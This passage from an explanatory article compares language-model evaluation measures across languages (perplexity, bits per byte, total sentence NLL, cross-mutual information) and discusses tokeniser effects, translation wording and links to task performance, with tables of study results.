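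*Apples to Apples?* reports results for GPT-2, an early model trained on English. Its total negative log-likelihood per sentence (using natural logarithms) averages 99 on English test sentences and 249 on their Russian translations, yet its perplexity is 49.8 in English and only 9.5 in Russian. These figures work out to about 25 tokens per sentence in English and 110 in Russian. Perplexity is lower in Russian because the tokeniser cuts Russian words into small fragments, and the next fragment of a word has far fewer plausible candidates than the next word. On a grammar test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-2 scores 97% in English and 43% in Russian.

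The total also depends on the tokeniser, though less directly. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token takes 16 bits, so the example sentence would take 48 bits in English and 96 in Russian, although the model has been trained on neither language. Training may shrink this difference but is not guaranteed to remove it.

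Using the same vocabulary size for every language doesn't solve the problem either. The size that gives an untrained model its lowest loss per byte is about 24,000 tokens in English, 117,000 in Russian and 504 in Hindi.

### Subtracting the difficulty of the target language

A translation system that works with probabilities also gives one to the reference translation, so evaluators can calculate the cost of the reference instead of counting its n-grams. But part of this cost has little to do with translation, because some languages are harder to predict than others even for a model that only has to continue a text. Cross-mutual information (XMI), which Bugliarello and colleagues introduced, removes that part:

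XMI(source → target) = H(target) − H(target | source)

H(target) is the average number of bits per sentence that a language model needs to predict the target text without the source sentence. H(target | source) is the average number the translation system needs when given the source sentence. The difference is how many bits the source saves. If a language has many ways to word the same thing, both terms rise, so much of the increase cancels out.

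The table adds these figures to some of the BLEU scores from their European Parliament experiment.

| Direction | BLEU | Bits without the source | Bits with the source | XMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish to English | 38.2 | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| English to Finnish | 30.5 | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 |
| Average into English | 43.5 | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Average from English | 38.7 | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |

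XMI is higher for translation from English than into English for all 20 languages, so Bugliarello and colleagues conclude that translating from English is easier. They also found no significant evidence that languages with many word endings are harder to translate into.

Given the source sentence, the systems have almost the same uncertainty in both directions, 57.3 bits into English and 57.5 from it. The five-bit difference in XMI arises because the other languages are harder to predict than English without the source. The higher XMI for translation from English therefore shows that the source sentence helps more, not that the translations are better.

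There is a theoretical reason to treat this difference as a shortcoming of the systems that translate into English. With perfect models, XMI would equal the mutual information between the two languages, which is the same in both directions. But language models are imperfect too, and a poor one raises H(target), and therefore XMI, even if the translation system is no better. Bugliarello and colleagues reduce this risk by building the language model from the part of the translation system that writes the target text, but they cannot rule it out.

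### Fifty small models in ten languages

*Apples to Apples?* tested how strongly six such measures depend on the length of the text. It used 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model was trained on about 2.3 million sentences in one language, mostly from film and television subtitles, and the content was the same across languages. The models then predicted sentences from FLORES-200, a parallel test set.

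One of the six measures, mean reciprocal rank, uses the position of the correct token in the model's list of guesses. The model gets 1 if the token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on. Higher is better for this measure and lower is better for the other five.

| Measure | Length of the text in | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 | 0.008 |
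| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 | < 0.001 |
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 | < 0.001 |
| Average NLL per token | Tokens | −0.93 | < 0.001 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| Sentence total | Characters | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Sentence total | Bytes | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Sentence total | Tokens | −0.19 | 0.19 |

All five averages make models look better when the text is longer. For those that divide the total by length, this is mostly arithmetic. In Bugliarello and colleagues' data, the totals without the source differ by less than 10% between the easiest and hardest of the 21 languages, so an average that divides by length depends mainly on the length.

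The sentence total has no significant correlation with length, but the evidence for characters and bytes comes from only ten languages, so a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant. The correlation with the number of characters is −0.38, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.3, so a strong relationship remains possible. The result for tokens uses all 50 models, but they are not independent observations because each language has five.

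A low correlation with length doesn't show that the sentence total measures a model's ability, so a second test uses BLOOM, a multilingual model with documented training data. The data are 31% English, 18% Chinese, less than 1% Arabic and a listed 0% Russian, so the model should be best at English and worst at Russian. Perplexity ranks Russian best because the tokeniser splits it into so many pieces. Bits per character and bits per byte both rank Chinese last. Only the sentence total puts the four languages in the expected order.

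This is good evidence against perplexity, but it is a fairly easy test for the total because the languages' shares of the data differ so much. It also checks only the order of the languages, not whether the gaps between them are the right size.

Rankings by sentence total vary more between test sets than rankings by the other measures. *Apples to Apples?* presents this as a strength, arguing that the other rankings are stable only because the lengths of texts in different languages are stable. But it also means a developer could get a different ranking of languages with another test set.

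### Does rewording change the ranking?

A sentence can have many correct translations, and some are easier for a model to predict than others. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) questioned comparisons of perplexity across languages on parallel text. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, illustrate the problem with invented scores. The Spanish *Sabe jugar al ajedrez* has a perplexity of 20. Its English translations "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" have perplexities of 22 and 18, so whether Spanish or English looks easier to predict depends on which translation the test uses.

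One test used 1,997 English news sentences with four German versions each. Two versions were separate translations, and the other two reworded those translations as much as possible. For 47% to 52% of the sentences, depending on the measure and model, the English score fell between the German ones, so the choice of German version determined which language looked easier.

Averaging over all the sentences gave a more consistent result. With a separate model for each language, the average loss per token was 6.91 in English and between 6.43 and 6.64 in the four German sets. But with one multilingual model, it was 7.05 in English and as high as 7.02 in German. That gap of 0.03 is smaller than the differences among the German sets, which were as large as 0.21.

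Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the German versions into a set with the easiest version of every sentence and a set with the hardest. With the separate models, these sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, compared with 6.91 for English. This is an extreme case, because no test-maker would choose the easiest wording every time, but a translator with a consistently plain style could still lower the average.

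*Apples to Apples?* replies that free rewording can change the information in a sentence. "Can you play chess?" might be about whether someone has time or a board, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules. The paper therefore repeated the experiment with only the two separate translations. It also added the total NLL per sentence, which Poelman and de Lhoneux had not tested, since their NLL is an average per token. English had a lower total than either German translation, and a lower total than the sets made from the easier or the harder translation of each sentence.

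The ranking of English and German was unstable in random samples of 1 to 100 sentences but became stable at about 500. A larger sample averages out chance differences in wording, although it wouldn't correct for a translator's consistent style. The reply also covers only one pair of languages, and the paper acknowledges that including the reworded versions could have changed the result. Still, the choice between ordinary translations seems to affect the sentence total much less than the original objection implies, at least for English and German.

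### Unequal information and missing probabilities

Even careful translations may not contain the same information. Mielke and colleagues point out that English nearly always marks whether a noun is singular or plural but need not indicate how the speaker knows something, while other languages have different requirements. In Turkish, for example, *geldi* means that someone came, while *gelmiş* usually means that someone apparently came. If the model assigns each ending a probability of one half, the ending adds one bit to the Turkish total that has no counterpart in the English total.

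Translators can also differ in how wordy they are. In one of Poelman and de Lhoneux's comparisons, French looked much harder than the other languages on measures based on total loss, which they attribute to its lengthy translations. The average loss per token was lower for French than for English.

*Apples to Apples?* accepts that the total may reflect both how well a model has learned a language and how much information the language conveys per sentence, and argues that every comparison across languages has this limitation. That may be so, but a total 5% higher in one language still doesn't show that the model is worse at that language.

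The method also requires reliable parallel text, which many languages lack. Translation errors can raise the total because a wrong word is usually harder to predict. Evaluators need the model's probabilities too, but companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal the probability of user-supplied text, and some translation systems don't calculate probabilities at all.

### Predicting text and doing a task

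A model can be good at predicting text without being equally good at the tasks people want it for. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied models with the same design and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. They correlated each model's bits per byte on the text of a test with its score on that test. If better prediction meant better performance, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.30 for grade-school maths, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for English grammar.

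Part of the reason is that the total depends on the exact wording of an answer. "She has 12 eggs left" and "There are 12 eggs left" are equally correct, but a model that strongly prefers the first will get a high total if the test uses the second. If a language has more ways to word the answer, a model that spreads its probability over all of them will get a higher total for any single one.

These models differed little in training, which makes a weak correlation more likely. Schaeffer and Koyejo also cite evidence that the probability of correct solutions tracks success on tasks as models train at larger scale. A comparison between French and Lingala involves both kinds of difference, since a model has usually been trained on far less Lingala and its tokeniser probably splits Lingala words into more pieces.

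*Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) found that information parity, a model's total loss on an English text divided by its total loss on the translation, was more closely related to performance on tasks that require understanding and reasoning. Differences in the number of tokens were more closely related to performance on grammatical tasks. For languages with no task benchmark, a measure of how well a model predicts text may be the only one available.
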